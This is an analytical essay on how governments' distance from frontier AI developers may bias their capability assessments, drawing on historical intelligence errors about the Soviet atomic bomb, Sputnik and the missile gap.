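# How distance from the research frontier distorts government assessments of AI capabilities

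## What distance from the frontier means and how an assessment can go wrong

Governments often have to judge what artificial intelligence can do. An export control on chips depends on some view of how far American models lead Chinese ones, and a plan to protect banks depends on some view of whether a model can break into computer networks unaided. A capability assessment is an official judgment about what a technology can do now or will be able to do by a stated date. The officials who assess AI mostly do not build the systems they assess, which come from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies are called frontier developers. The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, including models they have not yet released.

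Officials therefore judge AI capabilities from outside. This may lead them to err, perhaps consistently in one direction. Whether it does is partly a question about AI and partly an old question about intelligence estimates.

### Who builds frontier AI

In the 1940s the United States government built the atomic bomb itself, led by its laboratory at Los Alamos, and the early internet came out of research at a Pentagon agency. But private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, as Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security. Money explains much of this. AI has paying customers, and Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone were on course to invest as much as $320 billion in it in 2025, far more than any government programme.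 The United States houses about 74 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and private firms own almost 94 per cent of that.

When American officials estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb, they could not see the Soviet program, but they could ask their own weapons scientists how a bomb is made. With AI, officials are at a distance even from research in their own country. That distance is milder in some ways, since the companies publish, sell to governments and let some agencies test their models. The companies also lack knowledge that governments have. Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American weapons stockpile, because a company cannot tell by itself whether a model's answer would help somebody build a nuclear bomb.

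### Access, expertise and delay

An assessor can be far from the frontier in ways that are largely unrelated. The simplest is being unable to use the system. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier ones. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends American power grids and pipelines, still did not have access to it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

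Government can lack expertise even when nothing is secret. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives the example of electricity. Developers were using more and more computing power to train their models, and the trend was public. A small team could have projected the demand for energy years ahead, but no federal office had the staff or the mandate. This is a judgment in hindsight, and nobody can check what such a team would have written. Still, the example separates lack of expertise from lack of access, because more access would not have solved the problem.

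Distance also includes delay, the time knowledge takes to reach the people who decide. IFP describes briefings to American policymakers as infrequent, high-level and "sanitized", while what is publicly known circulates among experts. The harm from delay depends on how fast the technology changes. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that GPT-5, some two and a half years later, could complete tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. Task length therefore rose about 27 times, doubling roughly every six months. An official who relied in the summer of 2025 on a briefing from the summer before would have pictured a system limited to tasks about a quarter as long as current systems could complete. Unlike lack of access or lack of expertise, delay skews assessments in a predictable direction,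 because old information about a rising quantity leads to an underestimate unless the reader corrects for its age.

### How to score an assessment

To score a prediction, people need a capability described precisely enough that they can later agree whether it exists, a date or level, a stated probability, and an outcome. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", referring to systems expected in two to three years. His warning includes a capability and a rough date, but it is hard to score because it has no numerical probability and doesn't specify how anyone would establish that many more people had gained the ability.

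Some forecasts from 2022 make a better example, although officials did not make them. A group of subject experts and forecasters put the chance that an AI system would officially win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 a Google system won one. The Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The 8.6 per cent forecast scores (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the 2.3 per cent forecast scores 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

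One such miss proves little, since events with an 8 per cent chance sometimes happen. Suppose instead that an agency gave ten unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each, and five of them happened. A result that bad would occur by chance about once in 600 tries. But forecasts about AI are rarely unrelated. If overall progress is faster than people expected, all ten forecasts fail together, and they are much weaker evidence against the agency than ten separate mistakes would be.

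The wording of a forecast's outcome can matter as much as the arithmetic. Most of the expert virologists in one survey predicted that no AI model would surpass a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and Egan and colleagues count it as the equal of top-tier virologists. If equalling top virologists on a test counts as surpassing a top team, most of the experts surveyed were off by at least five years; otherwise, their forecast is still open.

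In one respect, forecasts of capabilities are easier to judge afterwards than forecasts of attacks. A government that expects an attack may prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong because it was useful, but a good defence against a capability does not remove the capability.

### Bias and scatter

An assessment underestimates a capability if it puts the arrival date too late or the level too low, and overestimates it if it puts the date too early or the level too high. The table shows the errors of two imaginary agencies that each predicted when five capabilities would arrive. Errors are in months, calculated as predicted date minus actual date, so a plus sign means an underestimate.

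| Capability | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +30 |
| 2 | +26 | −26 |
| 3 | +22 | +18 |
| 4 | +30 | −32 |
| 5 | +22 | +10 |
| Average error | +24 | 0 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 24 | 23 |

The agencies are wrong by about the same amount, but Agency A's errors are nearly all bias, meaning they fall in the same direction. Subtracting 24 months from each of its dates would leave no error larger than six months. Agency B's errors are scattered around zero, so no fixed correction would help. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the spread of the errors around their own average. That is 576 + 12.8 for Agency A and 0 + 604.8 for Agency B.

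But with only five cases and errors as large as Agency B's, an agency could easily average zero even if it had a true bias of a year in either direction. Pooling cases can also hide a bias. If Agency B's three late dates all concerned domestic companies and its two early dates both concerned a foreign rival, it has two opposite biases that cancel out in the average at the bottom of the table.

Ignorance of the frontier alone should lead governments to overestimate AI capabilities about as often as they underestimate them. Anyone who claims that distance biases their assessments in one direction therefore needs to explain what causes the bias.

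### What could push errors one way

One possible source of error is mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that the people they study think as they do. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes this habit. Applied to technology, it means assuming that others will take the same route as one's own side, at about the same pace. The resulting estimate can be too slow or too fast. A government that needed five years for a project, and expects a rival to need five, will underestimate the rival if it has found a shortcut and overestimate it if it lacks the factories. An official whose own agency takes three years to buy software may expect a similar pace from a company that releases a new model every few months.

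When assessors cannot observe a capability, they measure a proxy for it instead. For the atomic bomb the proxy was uranium ore, and for AI it is often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses training compute to define which models it covers. An estimate based on a proxy depends on both the measurement and the rate used to convert it into capability, and that rate becomes outdated without anyone noticing. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year, an analyst using a three-year-old conversion rate will think a rival needs eight times as much compute as it does, and will underestimate the rival. An analyst can just as easily overestimate a rival, for instance by counting chips that are idle or used only to serve customers.

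A third mechanism concerns how well an organisation can use the information it has. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, which is why firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. The paper studied companies, and applying its idea to governments is a further step because a ministry has no sales by which to measure success. But if the idea does apply, an agency that does its own technical work should get more out of the same disclosure than one that only reads reports, and this could be tested.

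Model testing shows how distance from the frontier might distort an assessment. A model's score depends on the tools and instructions it is given, and getting its best performance, known as elicitation, takes skill and repeated attempts. Unskilled testers will tend to get a low score and may take it as the model's true ability. They can also overestimate a model by mistaking brute force for a real solution. IFP notes that evaluators have to comb through hundreds of pages of a model's working to tell the two apart.

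The last mechanism affects how confident an assessment is more than whether it is too high or too low. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials came to believe in the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) places the least doubt at a middle distance from a technology, among people who use the results and are loyal to the programme but did not produce them. The makers doubt more because they know how much guesswork was involved, and so do outsiders who distrust the institution or favour another technology. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that trust grows steadily with closeness to a technology. Many government officials are at that middle distance from AI.

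*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in Britain, drawing on 24 interviews with scientists, policymakers and advisers, and on documents about computer models of livestock disease, mainly those from the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Officials felt unable to judge the models on technical grounds and relied on the modellers to tell them how uncertain the results were. Some, unlike MacKenzie's users, wanted to know more about the weaknesses. There is a faint parallel among the general public. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) reports that in European surveys of scientific knowledge, most wrong answers came from people who knew a middling amount.

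The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen has challenged the certainty trough with evidence from climate science. Several groups build each part of a large climate model, so it is hard to tell makers from users. Modellers were also sometimes worse than users at spotting faults in their own models. If the same holds for AI, moving closer to the developers would not always improve an official's judgment.

### Three rival claims

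Many who write about American AI policy hold that governments far from the frontier underestimate AI capabilities. The America First Policy Institute says the government has been "dangerously behind" for years. IFP finds that it was largely unprepared for Mythos despite more than a year of warnings. Both want Congress to increase funding for CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department (it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025). The argument from delay supports the view that distant governments underestimate capabilities, as do the forecasts about mathematics and virology. But a government can judge capabilities correctly and still fail to prepare, so showing that it underestimated them requires a record of its judgment. The mathematics and virology forecasts also came from experts outside government.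 If people without the government's distance from the frontier also expected progress to be too slow, something besides that distance contributed to the error.

The opposite claim is that governments overestimate AI capabilities because they can't check for themselves and take the companies' word. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that much of what the industry says about its products is hype. The study by Christley and colleagues shows that this sort of dependence can arise without bad faith, since modellers told them that admitting every doubt might lead officials to ignore sound advice. But the claim wrongly assumes that companies always have reason to exaggerate. Egan and colleagues write that companies also face pressure to stay quiet, because a developer that reports a danger in its model looks worse than a competitor that doesn't.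 They add that one company reportedly received legal advice against helping the government test for weapons risks. A government that depended on such a company would underestimate capabilities.

On the third view, organisation and politics explain more than distance does. The political scientist Richard Betts made the classic case for this view in a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable. Betts argued that the worst mistakes are most often made by the leaders who read the analysis, sometimes by the analysts, and seldom by those who collect the information. Leaders' policies and workload limit what they are ready to take in. Betts put politics and psychology ahead of organisational structure, and doubted that reform would fix much, because each remedy has a drawback. Analysts told to report the worst case, for example, will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms,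 until nobody listens to them.

The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic is an example. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had predicted the course of the epidemic well under the policy of wider culling. A later review found that new infections had peaked between 19 and 21 March, before that policy took effect. One modeller told Christley and colleagues that officials had generally used the models to support decisions they had already made. In such a case, better access to the models would have changed little. Comparing agencies with equal access and equal skill would test whether distance is the cause of mistakes in other records. If it is, the agencies should make roughly the same mistakes. If their mistakes differ, and each agency errs in the direction that suits its budget or its minister, something else must be the cause.

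## American estimates of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American officials had been trying to estimate the date for three years, and the date they considered most probable was almost four years too late. They were unusually well placed to make the estimate, because their country had built the only atomic bombs then in existence and many of the analysts came from the project that built them.

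The estimates came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), whose job was to combine the findings of all the American intelligence services. The CIA historian Steury (2005) traced them through the files in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946, in one paragraph of a general report on Soviet weapons, ORE predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The table also includes a June 1947 report that gave only an earliest date. Errors are in months, and a plus sign again means too late.

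| Report | Earliest date | Error | Likely date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | +4 | 1950 to 1953 | +4 to +52 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | +4 | none | |
| December 1947 | 1951 | +16 | 1953 or later | +40 or more |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | +10 | mid-1953 | +46 |
| August 1949 | mid-1950 | +10 | mid-1953 | +46 |

Steury writes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate" with analysis. A four-year window shrank to a single most probable date, near the end of the window farther from the actual date of the first bomb. The estimate narrowed despite little new evidence. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, the agency's director wrote that nothing received since December required a change in the argument, and that the analysts still had to project from American, British and Canadian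 experience. After learning that the Soviets had more uranium than they had supposed, the analysts raised the number of bombs they expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first one.

The historian Gordin noticed in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that both dates fit the figure almost everybody in Washington was quoting, "five years". Mid-1950 was five years after the first American bombs, and mid-1953 was five years after the estimate. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, often without specifying whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile.

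### Uranium ore as a proxy

The analysts could not follow the Soviet programme directly, as they had hoped, through published papers and the occasional secret source. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the war began, and the interior ministry ran the weapons sites, which were deep inside the country. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. The United States also had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in, but the Soviets caught and shot nearly all of them.

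So the analysts used the supply of uranium ore as a proxy. Every atomic bomb requires uranium, and geologists had surveyed the deposits before the war. The United States controlled nearly all the rich ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. An Anglo-American trust had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and from April 1946 Western export controls covered equipment for processing it.

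People knew little about where uranium could be found, because few had looked for it before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment. After the war, prospectors found that it was reasonably plentiful. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of this. As late as July 1949, an American interagency committee put Soviet output at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. According to comments that the State Department attached to the estimate, the committee attributed 470 to 700 tons of this to mines outside the Soviet Union, chiefly in Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

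Ore supply was a better guide to the size of a stockpile than to the date of a first bomb. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, gives the figures they used. Each ton of uranium that went through a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so a copy needed the plutonium from 15 to 30 tons of uranium, and a large reactor needed roughly 100 tons to run at all. In June 1947 the analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide. By these figures, a shortage of ore might have kept the Soviet arsenal small, but it would not have delayed the first bomb until 1953.

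### The American timetable

According to Lowenhaupt, the analysts worked like engineers, first calculating the least time a job could take and then judging how far it was likely to slip. They based the minimum on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the American bombs. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one that first ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, 31 and a half months after the Chicago reactor started. Adding the same interval to 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, and the analysts called January 1950 the absolute lower limit.

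The analysts did not know that the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. The Soviet test came 32 months later. Counting the American interval between first reactor and first test from that day would have given a test date of 8 August 1949, three weeks early. Steury holds that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. That seems too harsh for the earliest date, because the interval was almost exactly right and the analysts counted it from a starting point about six months too late, or later still in the 1948 estimate.

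The close match was partly luck, because the timetable left out factors that happened to offset one another. The Soviets had poorer ore than the Americans and a ruined economy. But they also had the US government's official history of its bomb project, published in 1945, and they knew that a bomb could work, which nobody in Chicago had known in 1942. Stalin could also force a hungry country to pay for a nuclear industry and strip factories from Eastern Europe to equip it. Gordin regards this power of Stalin's as the factor that nearly every forecaster missed.

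By the end of 1945 the Soviets had also recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, under leaders who included the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz. Their importance is easy to overstate. Steury describes Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, as having been on the verge of building a bomb, but Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, puts the German project just short of a working reactor, a much earlier stage.

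The Soviets also had spies in the Manhattan Project. Until at least July 1950, ORE did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from espionage. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that spying saved them a year or two. Without it, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the CIA's most probable date. Espionage can account for the whole error in the CIA's earliest date but only a quarter to a half of the error in its most probable one.

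The rest of the error has to come from the allowance for slippage. The mid-1953 estimate was 46 months too late. Ten of those months were already in the earliest date, and the analysts added the other 36 because they expected the Soviets to run into trouble. They thought ore was scarce, and in a March 1948 report they assumed that export controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of laboratory equipment. Lowenhaupt, who had helped apply the controls, later doubted that anyone could tell whether they had slowed the programme at all, though they did push Soviet industry to make a wider range of goods.

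### Calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts had evidence against their estimates. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin and reported that the plant had just begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into uranium metal, the fuel for a reactor that makes plutonium.

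By the middle of January 1947, other sources had confirmed the story and added details. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, at least 70 times the three to five tons a year that American companies were making for non-atomic purposes. The German radio industry had used about five tons a month during the war, but of much lower purity. Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that the calcium was distilled to remove traces of boron and a few other elements, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. When Spedding analysed samples from Bitterfeld later that year, they met American atomic standards.

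The intelligence services also found out where the calcium went. A source with access to the firm's records supplied papers for three rail cars that left Bitterfeld on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium metal. A British agent in the plant sent out monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Soviets did.

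Thirty tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have used up all the uranium the analysts believed they had, in store and in the ground, in less than four years. In their June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to indicate two plutonium reactors totalling 500 megawatts, but that the estimated reserves could not support a project of that size. Either the Soviets had more ore than the surveys showed, or they were ordering supplies for a programme they could not fuel. The analysts chose to believe the surveys and added that the programme was not going well.

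Two years later, the analysts still preferred the ore surveys to the calcium records. In mid-1949 the stock of distilled calcium was 680 tons, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The calcium stock alone could not have shown when the bomb would be ready, since a factory may stockpile a material long before using it, and Bitterfeld stopped distilling for about a year from July 1948. But the calcium figures came from current shipping records, while the ore figures came from prewar searches, made when there was little demand for uranium.

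The purity of the calcium the Soviets ordered also pointed to a graphite reactor, since heavy-water reactors tolerate many more impurities. A plutonium reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. American intelligence had firm evidence of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but, in the State Department's words, "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, they had chosen graphite in 1946 because it was quicker. Lowenhaupt supposes that the analysts missed the clue in the calcium because they expected the Soviets to do as the Americans did and use equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor.

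American officials reasoned the same way about signs, by July 1949, that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. The signs ought to have been alarming, but the State Department suggested in its comments that the Soviets, like the Americans during the war, had perhaps built the plant before they had anything to put through it.

### Groves and the scientists

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project and was the only person with access to every part of it, so his estimates help test whether closeness to the frontier makes for good ones. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets would need up to ten years. In October he estimated 5 to 20 years for another country, depending on the effort. In November he told the Senate that a Soviet programme in complete secrecy would take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", which would have meant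 1965.

Groves drew on consultations with the companies that had built the American plants for this estimate, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. An official at DuPont recalled that Soviet mechanics at an ammonia plant in Moscow were so bad at their work that they let the machinery pound itself to pieces. In June 1945 the president of Westinghouse thought that the Soviets, with German help, would need at least three years to get an electromagnetic separation plant fully working. DuPont's president estimated at least four or five years for a plutonium plant if they had the basic plans, and a vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten for a gaseous diffusion plant if they lacked American knowledge.

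These plants are alternative ways of making the explosive material, so a country needs only one. Groves seems to have had the slowest in mind. In a June 1948 magazine article, he argued that the Soviets could not build a bomb within ten years even with the complete American blueprints, and dwelt on the 12,000 drawings that the diffusion plant had required. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it needed none of those drawings. Houghton calls this reasoning a classic case of mirror-imaging, but it was an unusual one, because Groves expected the Soviets to take the American route at a small fraction of the American speed.

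Several scientists came closer. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. Both forecasts implied a bomb in 1951, about two years after the actual test. Other scientists were further off. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, gave 1952 as the earliest date and said he would not be surprised by 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, wrote in the same year that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come".

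According to Gordin, people with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviet bomb to take longer, and the shorter estimates of less informed people were closer to the truth. Part of the reason is that Groves knew about the highly classified uranium monopoly, which did hamper the Soviets, but he gave it too much weight. Engineers also tended to think the hard part of a bomb was the industry, which they had struggled to build, while physicists thought it was the physics, which Soviet physicists could plainly do. Gordin does not credit the physicists with much foresight, since industry and ore were what slowed the Soviets most.

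None of these people could see into the Soviet programme, so comparing them gives some indication of how expertise affects forecasts when access is missing. Knowing in detail how hard the bomb had been to build made some of them more confident that others would fail. Unlike MacKenzie's missile engineers, who doubted their own work, Groves was judging somebody else's. The pattern is loose and rests on only a handful of forecasters. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, an outsider, guessed in December 1945 that the Soviets would need two years, which was too early, and within six months he had raised his estimate to five.

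Policy may also have shaped these estimates. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues of Houghton's history of atomic intelligence, Nancy Gallagher argues that Groves and like-minded officials sustained the belief in a slow Soviet programme because it supported their case for competing with Moscow. In her account, they shut out scientists such as Oppenheimer, who knew how fast the Soviets could move. Oppenheimer's letter of 1948 is hard to reconcile with that account. The scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy also stood to gain from predicting an early Soviet bomb, because a monopoly that would soon end was easier to bargain away. The armed services were similarly divided. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured an early date and the Navy a late one, though both belonged to the committee that issued the joint estimate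 in July 1949.

### A few months or four years

The CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee on 17 October 1949 that the estimate had been out by only "a few months". He also said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." Even measured from mid-1950, the earlier of the estimate's two dates, the error was ten months. Senator Brian McMahon, the chairman, read out the other date, mid-1953, which the estimate had called the most probable. A Republican colleague, Eugene Milliken, called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

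Hillenkoetter's memorandum of July 1948 described a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 as "remotely possible". The Soviets tested their first bomb ten months before that date. If "remotely possible" meant a 5 per cent chance, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. Mid-1950 was also meant to be a cautious date. Military planners used it, and the State Department explained that for their sake the committee assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

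### Explanations for the error

Lowenhaupt blames "hubris" for keeping the analysts from suspecting their own ore figures. Steury suggests that people trained in science were used to hard data and uneasy with reports from secret informants. This explanation has some merit, but the analysts did not reject all such reports. The July 1948 memorandum told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That claim can hardly have come from hard data, and the analysts presumably passed it on because it agreed with what they already thought.

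Lack of attention is another possible explanation for the error. ORE wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was about the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the chance of a communist election victory in Italy seemed more urgent. This explanation fits the office's senior staff better than the specialists, who reported periodically on the programme and, by Lowenhaupt's account, tracked calcium shipments for years.

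Poor coordination damaged the estimates in September 1949. On the 3rd, an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris from the test. On the 9th, Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. On the 20th, Burr found, Hillenkoetter's own analysts at ORE repeated in a paper that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although he had already told the president that one had likely exploded.

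Poor coordination is harder to blame for the estimate itself. The State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission had all reviewed the 1948 figures and agreed with them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which also relied mainly on the supply of uranium, forecast a bomb by January 1951, 16 months late. Its error was in the same direction as the American one but much smaller. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained after the test that the estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Having more agencies review the same surveys could not have fixed that reliance on old data.

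Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* argues the opposite, that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves ran it centrally and failed against the Soviet Union because the government broke up that system. The reviewers Jackson and colleagues brought together were unconvinced. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure Germany was not building a bomb only after Allied troops reached German laboratories and scientists, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner puts more weight on the barriers that kept outside scientists away from intelligence work after the war.

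The German case fits poorly with any claim that distance leads to underestimates. Before the invasion, Groves and the project's scientists knew no more about German laboratories than they later knew about Soviet ones, yet they overestimated Germany's progress. They admired German physics, assumed that Germany was ahead, and played down reports that it had no significant weapons programme. Caution partly explains this, since missing a Nazi bomb would have been catastrophic and a false alarm would have done little harm. But each error also matched their opinion of that country's science, which was slow to change. When the Air Force's evidence of the Soviet test reached Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, he at first refused to believe it.

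## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

American intelligence had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came in 1949. Its analysts predicted Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to within a few months, but then greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. They were judging a closed country from outside in all three cases, so distance alone does not explain why they first underestimated Soviet progress and later overestimated it.

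### The warnings before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. American newspapers called the launch an intelligence failure, but *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) documents three years of warnings in the CIA's files.

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to CIA director Allen Dulles, wrote that somebody could almost certainly launch a small satellite within three years, and that the United States should do it first for the prestige. In December 1955 the intelligence services judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint report to the president, that the Soviets could have a simple satellite up by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviets spared no expense. Dulles told the National Security Council in January 1957 that the Soviets would be capable of a launch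 early that year, and the next joint estimate, in March, also gave 1957 as the date.

Nobody predicted the exact day of Sputnik's launch. In July 1957 Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to put a probability on any date. A report later that month quoted a Soviet scientist as saying September or October, but another, four days before the launch, left the impression that it was not close. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, later said, however, that by May her unit had a launch window of 20 September to 4 October, and that a colleague refused to circulate it because he believed nothing the Soviets said. Ryan and Keeley found no report that specific from before July.

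An internal CIA review in 1958 distinguished between saying the Soviets could do something and predicting that they would, a distinction that mattered a great deal for missiles. The analysts had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, and were proud when it happened, but they had never predicted it.

Sputnik did not surprise President Eisenhower, who had read the warnings and thought a Soviet satellite unimportant. In 1955 his administration had chosen the Navy's satellite project over an Army one that promised to be ready a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted the satellite to look like science, and he did not want it to delay work on military missiles. His advisers had told him that the first country into orbit would gain prestige, but five days after the launch he told reporters that the satellite program had never been a race. The public had not heard these warnings. The CIA had briefed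 a few senior members of Congress, but the committee on atomic energy received five briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957 with no recorded mention of a satellite. Ryan and Keeley doubt that a more exact warning would have changed Eisenhower's mind. The case fits Richard Betts's view that the decisive mistakes are usually made by the leaders who read the analysis.

This account appeared in the CIA's own journal, and a private group that publishes declassified documents, the National Security Archive, contradicts it. The Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) holds that American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik. The estimates support Ryan and Keeley on Sputnik, but the Archive has a better case on the first ICBM tests. When Moscow announced a successful flight on 26 August 1957, the CIA's deputy director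 could neither confirm nor deny it to Congress. The agencies took until 18 September to conclude, in the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), that the Soviets had probably flown two ICBMs.

### Counting missiles nobody had seen

Sputnik and the ICBM flights changed the estimates within weeks. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a December 1957 briefing, the agencies had moved their expected date for a first operational capability from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. A first operational capability meant up to ten missiles with trained crews at finished launch sites. The first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes, and by the end of that year the Soviets had deployed only two. The original estimate had been about right,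 and the revised one was at least six months too early.

The error in numbers was far larger. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that the Soviets could probably go from their first ten ICBMs to 100 in a year, and to 500 in two or at most three. The agencies had no evidence of a production line or a launch site in the field. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) explains that the analysts did not know what the Soviets intended, so they picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily, as yardsticks for how fast Soviet industry could produce and deploy missiles. A footnote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) warned that the numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

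Many readers took the estimates as a forecast anyway. Even the Arms Control Association's history, written long afterwards, calls the figure of 100 a CIA projection. The CIA officer Howard Stoertz reviewed the episode in a 1968 paper, now filed in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and found that people in public life had compared estimated Soviet capabilities with planned American programmes. Comparing the most that one country could build with what the other had decided to build was likely to show a gap.

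The table compares the main estimates with what the Soviets turned out to have. The figures up to 1958 are for capacity, and the later ones are for the force the analysts thought likely. These documents contain no exact count for mid-1961, but Stoertz calls even the last estimate, 10 to 25, somewhat high.

| Date of estimate | Period | Estimated ICBMs | Actual ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 at the earliest | 500 | 2 at most |
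| August 1958 | during 1960 | 100 | 2 at year's end |
| February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 2 at most |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | below 25 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | below 25 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | below 25 |
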